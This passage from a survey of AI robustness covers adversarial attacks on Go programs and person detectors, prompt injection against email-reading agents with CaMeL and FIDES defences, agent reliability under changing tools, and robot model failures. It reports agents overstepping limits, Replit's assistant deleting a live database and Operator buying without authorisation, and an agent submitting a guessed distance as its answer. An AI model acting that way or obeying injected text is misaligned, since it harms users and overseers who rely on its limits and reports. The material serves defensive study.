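These figures also bound the robust error. At a radius of 1, it is at least 43%, because the classifier gets that many images wrong without any attack, and at most about 63%, because the other 37% have a certificate. An attack that worked on more images would raise the lower bound, but only a better proof could reduce the upper one.

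### Changes outside the certified set

The certificate covers only a ball of radius R around the image. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues show that some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. These two probabilities alone therefore can't support a guarantee for any larger region.

But people don't judge changes to an image by their length. Brightening a whole photograph by 1% of the range is practically invisible, but the change has a length of 3.9, more than three times the radius in the example. The classifier would probably still classify the brightened photograph correctly, though the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and alters each value there by half its range makes a change with a length of about 19.

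*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes. The developer still has to choose the shape in advance, and the attacker can then look for a change outside that region. A certificate with a stated radius therefore gives a guarantee within that radius, but it does not cover attacks that the developer did not foresee and include in Δ.

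An attacker can sometimes stop the system from answering even with a change inside the ball. The system abstains when no answer is clearly the most common, and a change slightly shorter than R can bring the top two answers close together. Abstaining avoids a wrong prediction, but a robot that needs a prediction to brake can't brake when the system abstains.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

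The board game Go has a very narrow threat model because an attacker can only make legal moves. Programs have played far better than any human for years. Go is therefore a favorable case for testing whether high average performance protects a system from attack.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary, a second program that played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights.

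The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The experimenters added a rule against such passes, and that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

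This adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

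### What happened after retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including a small share of training games that started from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

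Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. After KataGo's developers added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to the training data, another ring attack beat the resulting network.

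| KataGo network | Attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, retrained | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, retrained | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, retrained | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
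| May 2024, retrained | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move and only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds used more computation, 26% as much as the defended program, and won 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

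Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, didn't remove the weakness either. An adversary trained against the new program won 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never face an opponent that builds such rings.

Retraining did make KataGo harder to beat, since new adversaries needed more computation and often did worse against deeper search. Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining might make attacks require an impractical amount of computation. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But language models and robots face far more possible inputs than Go programs do, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to defend.

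### Patches that hide a person

Attackers can also target a model's visual input. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested square patches that someone could wear on a shirt to avoid detection. They compared six object detectors with five small vision-language models that draw a box around a person on request. For each model, they trained one patch on 1,324 photographs, with full access to the model's internals. They then tested it on 331 similar photographs and on 999 street scenes, recorded from a moving vehicle, that were not used to train the patch.

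A patch can hide a person just by covering part of them, so the experimenters counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. The attack succeeded if no box overlapped the person's true position well enough, either because the model drew no box or because it put one in the wrong place, sometimes on the patch itself.

On familiar photographs, the attacks succeeded in 18% to 78% of cases against the detectors and in 9% to 58% against the vision-language models. The ranges overlap so much that the choice of model matters more than the choice of type. Each cell below gives the rate on familiar photographs, followed by the rate on street scenes.

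| Model | Attack succeeds | No box | Box in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3% / 86.1% | 72.8% / 81.5% | 5.5% / 4.6% |
| GDINO-Base (detector) | 54.9% / 40.2% | 29.9% / 1.4% | 25.0% / 38.9% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7% / 35.4% | 56.7% / 4.6% | 1.0% / 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 55.2% / 15.4% | 53.4% / 8.9% | 1.9% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1% / 39.7% | 0% / 0% | 20.1% / 39.7% |

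On the street scenes, the share of InternVL3-2B's failures that came with a plausible box in the wrong place rose from under 2% to about 87%. The first column doesn't show this change, and on its own it makes the model look safer. A robot that follows an employee around a warehouse can stop when it gets no box, but if it gets a box around a shelf, it may drive towards the shelf.

Liang and colleagues link the type of failure to how a model writes its answer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special marker, and the patch suppresses the box by making that marker unlikely. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch can shift the box but not suppress it.

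A downstream system can notice a missing box only when a person is known to be there. Liang and colleagues treat a missing box as the failure that such a system can notice, which holds in these tests because every photograph contained exactly one person. A robot checking whether the pavement is clear could not distinguish a missing box from an empty pavement.

The figures for InternVL3-2B on street scenes are also less reliable than the rest. Without any patch, the model located only 27.6% of the people in them, and its attack rate there was measured on 305 photographs. A model that finds people so unreliably may misplace some boxes even when nobody wears a patch, so the patch may not have caused the whole increase. The fall in attack success doesn't show that the model would be safer on a real street, because an attacker could train a new patch on street scenes. All the patches were added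 to photographs digitally, so the study doesn't show how well printed ones would work.

### A measurement, not a bound

Developers of language models have run into the same problem as KataGo's developers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recently published defences. Success rates were above 90% against most of them, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

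A success rate against past attacks therefore measures only those attacks and does not bound what an attacker can achieve. If an adversary wins none of 50 games, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on its win rate. That limit may well have been correct for the old Go adversary, but the retrained one won 47% of its games, even though KataGo was examining 128 times as many positions per move.

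More games against the old adversary would only have tightened a limit that didn't apply to the new one. A successful attack establishes a lower bound on robust error, but failed attacks don't show how high the error could be. A single success may be enough for a spammer who can resend whatever gets through.

Nasr and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use attackers who know the defence, adapt to it and have considerable resources. The result is still only a lower limit on the robust error, but a much more informative one. It also helps to report the resources an attack requires, as the Go researchers did, because a defence that increases them a hundredfold may be worth having even if it can't prevent the attack.

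### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to design the system so that an attacker's text can't determine which actions the system takes. For example, an LLM agent that reads customers' emails might obey an instruction in one of them as if the agent's operator had written it, which is called prompt injection. A design that keeps the email's text out of the decision doesn't have to recognise each new attack, as a filter for suspicious text would.

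The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

- A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees the emails.
- A quarantined language model reads the emails and extracts what the plan asks for, such as an address. It has no access to tools.
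- An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an employee of the delivery company tells the agent to find the new address in a customer's email and send the parcel there. The email also contains the sentence "Refund all my previous orders." The plan has no refund step, and the quarantined model can't add one, so the sentence has no effect.

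But the sender can still choose the address. If the email is a forgery, the agent carries out the correct plan and sends the parcel to a thief. To prevent this, the tags mark the address as coming from an untrusted email, and a policy can then block the delivery unless the address is already on the customer's account, though this also blocks deliveries to honest customers who have moved.

### What has been proved

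The proofs concern the flow of information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret". They proved a property called noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Roughly, if two runs differ only in the untrusted text, then

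P(trusted result | text A) = P(trusted result | text B),

leaving aside runs that never finish. A proof checker has verified the theorem, and it covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model.

Unlike the guarantee from randomised smoothing, which covers only short changes, noninterference covers any text the attacker writes, because that text has no influence on the protected results. The defender therefore does not need to foresee the attack.

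Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and they found leaks in its tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change and stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

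CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before the agent does anything. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and tests it against rules about the whole run, such as "never disconnect a computer before someone has approved it". If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the offending sequence of steps to the privileged model, which can try again. The check assumes a loop can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

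All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. CaMeL and CaMeLoT trust the user's request, the operator's instructions and the output of some tools, so an attacker who can write to a trusted source is outside their threat model. Somebody also has to label each source correctly and write policies that forbid the harmful actions. The quarantined model can still return a false summary, which may mislead the person who reads it even if the agent takes no forbidden action.

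### How many tasks are lost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains why some tasks are harder to protect than others. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer would work whatever the data contain. "Forward my latest email to my manager" can be data-independent, since the agent doesn't need to read the email. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

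The FIDES system tries to make some data-dependent tasks possible again by limiting what the quarantined model can return. If the agent only needs to know whether a customer wants a refund, FIDES can restrict the model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may still change the answer from no to yes but can't use it to pass the agent an instruction.

The cost of these designs varies a lot. The published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections:

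- With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. With the policy checks switched off, every design in the comparison, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.
- With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used the GPT-4o model, and 16% more with the o1 model. With policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.
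- On the banking tasks, switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed, according to Garby and colleagues. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

The attack results here also come from a fixed set of attacks. They are better evidence than usual because an argument about the design supports them, but that argument covers only actions the policy forbids.

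For a request such as "do whatever this customer asks", the email has to influence the agent's actions, so isolating the actions from the email would defeat the purpose of the request. The operator can instead ask a person to approve each action. But Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of approval requests, and an attacker can try to deceive the person too.

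## How do LLM agents fail when tools, users and data change?

An LLM agent can also fail when nobody attacks it. Providers update their tools, customers phrase requests in new ways, and companies move into new lines of business. Any of these changes can happen while an agent is halfway through a task, after it has acted on assumptions that no longer hold.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this problem OpenAgent and distinguish four kinds of shift. Suppose the delivery company has an agent that answers customers and books deliveries:

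- Query shift: customers ask differently. "Where's my stuff?" replaces "Please track parcel 4471."
- Action shift: the available tools change. The provider of the tracking tool renames it, changes what it does under the old name, or merges it with another tool.
- Observation shift: the tools' replies change. The tracking tool starts to return nothing, or an error message that recommends a newer tool.
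- Domain shift: the requests, tools and replies all change together, but the logic of the task stays the same. The company starts using the agent to book hospital appointments.

### Why errors compound

An agent's early mistake can affect the rest of its task, because the agent adds every tool's reply to its history and chooses its later actions from that history. If it looks up the wrong customer at the second step, it may go on to find that customer's address, book the van and send the confirmation without making another mistake. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next photograph it receives.

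Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting each step wrong, and any unrepaired error spoils the result. Without repairs, it completes about 74% of six-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. If it notices and repairs four in five of its errors, it completes about 94% and 60%. Using feedback to repair errors therefore matters a great deal over long tasks. The calculation treats errors as independent, but a changed tool can cause errors in every step that uses it.

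People may also notice the error late. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* defines an agentic system partly as one that people check much less often than it acts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an early warning from 2023, when Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had led to invented facts and hostile replies.

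### A small agent in a sandbox

Live services change unpredictably, so Lv and colleagues built a sandbox in which they could change one thing at a time. It has 12 tools and a database of places in Beijing. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers so that a model can't answer from memory. A typical question gives a phone number and asks for the location. The agent has to look up the name for that number, then the coordinates for that name. Questions take one to six steps.

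Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, was trained in two ways. In supervised training, the model imitates recorded successful runs. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and gets a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. The dataset has 6,050 training examples and 880 test examples, and the two sets involve different places.

The table shows the accuracy of the fully trained agents. Each range covers three separate tests, in which the experimenters altered the tool that calculates distances, the one that finds coordinates or the one that gives ticket prices.

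| Change in the environment | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| A tool gets a new name with the same meaning | 75–82% | 88–92% |
| A tool gets a random name | 60–68% | 79–91% |
| A tool keeps its name, but its description forbids the old use | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| A tool returns nothing | 46–62% | 50–69% |
| A tool returns an error that names a replacement | 49–65% | 89–90% |
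| The question comes with a lot of irrelevant text | 75% | 61% |
| The tools have to run in the opposite order | 40% | 44% |
| The questions and tools are medical | 59% | 88% |

These figures cover all 880 questions, including many that don't need the altered tool, so accuracy on the affected questions must have fallen further.

The forbidden tools were traps. For example, according to its new description, the distance tool returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai to test the connection. A tool with an unfamiliar name now did the real calculation. In one run, an agent read this description, called the old tool with the coordinates of Beijing and Shanghai, and gave the result as the answer to a question about two other places.

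An empty reply from a tool is also hard to handle because it gives no sign of an error. The agent has to infer that something is wrong and try another tool that does the same job. Reinforcement learning helped much more when the reply named the replacement tool than when it was empty. But reinforcement learning also made the agent more sensitive to wording. When the question was surrounded by small talk, the score of the agent trained this way fell by 30 percentage points, compared with only 7 for the supervised agent.

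Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results only partly support this. When a tool was forbidden, the reinforcement-learning agent kept 82% to 93% of its normal accuracy after 40 training steps and 70% to 80% after 280, though its absolute accuracy still rose. The supervised agent improved with more training in the same test. With the ticket-price tool forbidden, its accuracy rose from 21% after 200 steps to 41% after 800.

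### Familiar names and forced answers

The study names one characteristic failure for each kind of training. The supervised agent's failure is symbolic anchoring, which means relying on a tool's familiar name instead of its current description. This would explain why random names and forbidden tools hurt its performance so much. The agent also tended to treat any reply as confirmation that its plan was working, perhaps because it had learned only from successful runs.

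The reinforcement-learning agent's failure, boundary blindness, means not stopping when a task has become impossible. To test for it, the experimenters made a necessary tool fail and offered no alternative. In one run, the supervised agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres, as if the tool had worked. The reinforcement-learning agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, proposed to assume a distance of about 10,000 metres, and submitted that number as its answer. A program that reads only the answer field would miss the word "assume", which a person reading the whole reply would see.

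The supervised agent refused at most 0.3% of these impossible tasks, compared with 12.2% for the model before training. The reinforcement-learning agent sometimes refused, but Lv and colleagues describe its ability to refuse as limited too.

They suggest that the cause is the reward, which was designed as if every problem had a solution. A correct answer earns 0.8 and correct formatting up to 0.2. A well-formatted guess that is right with probability p earns 0.8p + 0.2 on average, while a well-formatted refusal earns 0.2, so guessing never earns less than refusing. If a wrong answer lost 0.8, refusing would score higher on average whenever the agent had less than an even chance of being right. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by changing the reward.

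### Practising with disturbances

To remedy the supervised agent's failures, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of its training examples. Some of the altered examples contain unexpected feedback followed by a suitable correction, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some use renamed tools. They also trained agents with only one of these changes.

The first three result columns show the change in accuracy as a share of normal accuracy. In the forbidden-tool test, one tool was altered. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

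| Added to the training data | Forbidden tool | Reply names a replacement | Opposite order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50% | −45% | −28% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30% | −3% | −27% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −39% | −37% | −32% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −15% | −34% | −11% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4% | −5% | −10% | 99.6% |

The full remedy clearly works on these tests, but its gain is uncertain for tools in the opposite order, because the untreated agent's loss there is 52% in the study's detailed results, not 28%. The study also doesn't report how often the treated agent refuses questions it could have answered. The agent can't be refusing most of them, because its accuracy in the other tests stayed close to normal.

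Each addition mostly helped with the kind of change it resembled. For example, an agent that had practised recovering from unexpected feedback still almost never refused an impossible task. The experimenters kept the exact test variations out of the training data, but they knew which kinds of change to cover. A developer in an open world knows only some of the kinds of change an agent will face. Outlier exposure has the same limitation for images.

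Lv and colleagues also tested whether the failures depend on the sandbox's artificial tools. They replaced the distance calculator with a live driving-distance service, retrained both agents and found the same patterns. But that test used the same small model, trained on one narrow set of tasks. These percentages don't predict how often frontier models would fail, because those models are far larger and learn from a much wider range of tools. The study also doesn't measure the harm a wrong action might do, because its tools only look things up.

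### Fifteen larger models

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents. A correct result may follow from an unsafe sequence of actions, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure, and nobody can list the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet. They therefore use twelve metrics in four groups:

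- Consistency (four metrics): when the agent repeats a task, does it get the same outcome, take similar actions, take them in a similar order and use similar resources?
- Robustness (three): what share of its accuracy does it keep when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when the request has different wording?
- Predictability (three): does its stated confidence match its success rate, and is it higher for successes than for failures? The third metric, the Brier score, combines both questions.
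- Safety (two): how often does the agent break a rule, and how serious are the violations?

For outcome consistency, each agent attempts each of T tasks five times. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful attempts at task t, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other solves every task in three out of five attempts and scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it. A high score doesn't mean an agent is accurate, since one that always fails also scores 1. Low scores need careful interpretation too, because with only five attempts per task, an agent whose results were coin tosses would score 0.2 on average.

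The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 99%, and so does one that commits four minor violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters, but this example shows that the safety score can hide them too.

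The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues injected tool, login and connection errors with a probability of 20%, and when they changed field names and date formats. The small agents did much worse with broken tools, but the sandbox's tools stayed broken, whereas a random fault may disappear when the agent tries again. Rabanser and colleagues add that they tested only a subset of the disturbances agents face in use.

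Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. The reinforcement-learning agent in the sandbox had the same weakness. I find the two results more convincing together than either alone because the studies are very different. The weakness is awkward for developers because they can't control how users write.

Consistency was low even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

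Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but this didn't mean they could tell which tasks they would fail. On GAIA, that ability had hardly improved, and some of the newest models were worse at it. On τ-bench, it had generally improved from a low level, but for most models, keeping only their most confident answers was no better than keeping answers at random. These confidence scores would be of little use to a company that planned to send its agent's doubtful cases to an employee.

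The newest models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Another language model judged the violations, so its errors affect these results.

Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the period, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The gap is partly due to how the overall reliability score is calculated. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two-ninths of it comes from the two kinds of robustness that were already near their maximum. Another ninth depends on whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order every time, which Rabanser and colleagues agree isn't always desirable. But low outcome consistency and poor warnings of failure are problems however the score is weighted.

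Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. If two agents were equally accurate, a company would prefer the one whose failures it can anticipate.

### Is it the same problem as moving a robot out of a simulator?

A robot that learns in a simulator often does worse in the real world, a loss that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers who test LLM agents keep rediscovering this problem and should borrow the existing solutions. They define the gap for a policy π as

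G(π) = performance in the simulator − performance in the real environment,

and trace it to four parts of a Markov decision process. An LLM agent's observations are requests, tool descriptions and replies. Its actions are tool calls, its transitions are whatever those calls cause, and its reward should include costs and delays as well as success.

The comparison with robots works well for observations. A robot has trouble when its camera differs from the simulated one, and an agent has similar trouble when a user writes in another language but the tools accept only English values, as many do. In a multilingual test that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a Chinese word into a field that required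 English. Adding more text in a language may not solve this, because both models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less Igbo text exists online.

The comparison works less well for learning about a change. The NovGrid agent could learn only by trial and error that a different key now opened the door, but a language model can read about a new tool before using it. When an error message named a replacement, the reinforcement-learning agent in the sandbox switched to it within a single run. It also used new tools that combined two steps into one, whereas DreamerV2 in Balloch's experiments never found the shortcut across the lava. But documentation can be wrong or out of date, and the supervised agent often ignored it.

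The classical remedies also depend on knowing in advance what might change and by how much, which isn't known in an open world. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings, such as friction, during training so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions, but somebody has to choose the settings and their ranges. Liu and colleagues also recommend a method that prepares a policy for the worst transitions within a limit, but nobody knows a limit on how a company's tools, customers and data might change over the next year. Their paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test these remedies on LLM agents. The altered training runs in the OpenAgent study amount to a small trial of domain randomisation, in which training on each kind of change helped mainly with similar changes.

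The analogy also fails when the agent faces an opponent, because a person who plants instructions in an email can respond to whatever the agent has learned. Because G(π) compares two averages, it can be zero for an agent that does its routine work as well as ever but destroys something valuable once a year.

### Failures in use

Two incidents from 2025 involved actions of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues, who rely partly on press reports, describe both:

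- Replit's coding assistant deleted a live company database despite instructions that forbade it. The false assumption was that a written instruction would work as a barrier. The environment still allowed the deletion, and an agent without permission to delete the database couldn't have done it, whatever it made of the instruction.
- OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's authorisation. The false assumption was that the agent would always stop for confirmation before it spent money. A payment system that itself required the confirmation would not have depended on the agent to ask.

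In both cases, the users were wrong about which actions the environment allowed the agent to take. Neither case required a new kind of object or an unknown tool, since databases and online shops are familiar to language models.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic tests with their metrics could have revealed both weaknesses before release. Tests of severe violations and of reworded rules would certainly have been worthwhile, but their τ-bench protocol has only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. If an agent committed no severe violations in those runs, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on its violation rate at about 2.3%, and the true limit is higher because attempts at the same task aren't independent. At a rate of 2.3%, an agent that handles a thousand requests a day could commit more than twenty severe violations daily. Testers could instead stage situations that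 might lead an agent to delete something, but, as in the hazard example, they can stage only the situations they think of.

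## What carries over to robots, and what does a physical body add?

Many robots now run on the same kinds of model as chatbots and LLM agents, so they share many of the same failures. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, describe the jobs that a foundation model can do in a robot. For the delivery robot, these would be:

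- Perception: a vision-language model finds and names the objects in the camera image, including types that the robot's developers never trained it on.
- Planning: a language model turns "take this parcel to the second floor" into a list of skills the robot already has, such as calling the lift and opening a door.
- Control: a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. OpenVLA, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on recordings of robots at work.

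A perception model can mistake a scooter for a bicycle or miss a person wearing an adversarial patch. A planner can misinterpret an instruction, as an LLM agent can. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can make both kinds of mistake, and it may not output a plan that people can check.

### Doing nothing is also an action

A chatbot that declines to answer usually does no harm, but a robot may already be moving when it becomes uncertain. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels two metres while it waits one second for its planner to reply. Some vision-language-action (VLA) models also plan a short series of movements and carry out part of it before they plan again. A blow or a spill can't be undone, and stopping doesn't always remove the danger, for example when an arm freezes while holding a pan of boiling water.

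Some of the methods described earlier end with the system stopping safely. Goel and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, ignores any harm after the policy stops, which seemed reasonable for a car that can pull over. But pulling over added to the harm in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator that November, the taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash.

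Pulling over was a safety measure, and it makes sense after many minor collisions because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The right fallback depends on the situation, so a robot that is unsure what has happened may also be unsure how to stop safely.

Engineers have usually limited such problems by restricting where and how a machine may operate. DARPA's SAFRON programme (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments) seeks assurance that would hold for robots that take instructions in ordinary language and work in unrestricted places, sometimes on tasks they have never practised. DARPA considers current methods inadequate for this. It says such robots must not hallucinate, show false confidence or be open to jailbreaking (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards). Applications closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the work as still under way.

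### What happens when somebody moves the camera

Developers of VLA models usually report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's tests reuse the tasks, objects and instructions from the training data, with changes in starting position too small to see. A high score therefore depends heavily on the closed-set assumption.

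In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models by changing one aspect of the simulated scene at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten and for a newer model from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
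| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |

Not all of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing around the scene by up to 75 degrees. Still, a person could do these tasks from either viewpoint, and a company that reinstalls a camera might well change its angle.

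The newer model has almost solved the problem of a changed starting pose for the arm, but not that of a moved camera. Other models from 2026 have different weaknesses. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds 88.6% of the time whether or not the instruction is reworded, but only 9.8% of the time when the camera moves. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates. It scores 98.3% under changed lighting, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting pose. Good results on one kind of change therefore don't show that a model will handle another.

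Some of the good scores are also misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did well with reworded instructions, but the rewording made little difference because the model largely ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models almost always failed, and often carried out the movements for the original object.

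Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior in other tests. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. The later π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, compared with 0% for the other two models.

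More varied training data helps robots, as it did LLM agents. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its average score across all the changes rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a different pose. The same software generated the altered scenes for training and testing, so the gain may be smaller for changes that nobody programmed into it. When Fei and colleagues made two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than its results on each change alone would predict.

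These are all simulations. Fewer results are available from real robots, but success rates also fall there in unfamiliar conditions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks a model was trained on and 30% to 60% on new ones. In *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), π0 never succeeded on the researchers' own robot until they had trained it on 20 demonstrations. The published scores imply that about 58% of its attempts failed in a later test with clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

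### A planner that asks first

A robot that often fails in new conditions might ask a person before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

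To set the threshold, the developers collect example situations, label the right option in each, and record the probability p that the model gave it. With N examples and a permitted failure rate ε, they sort the values of 1 − p from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

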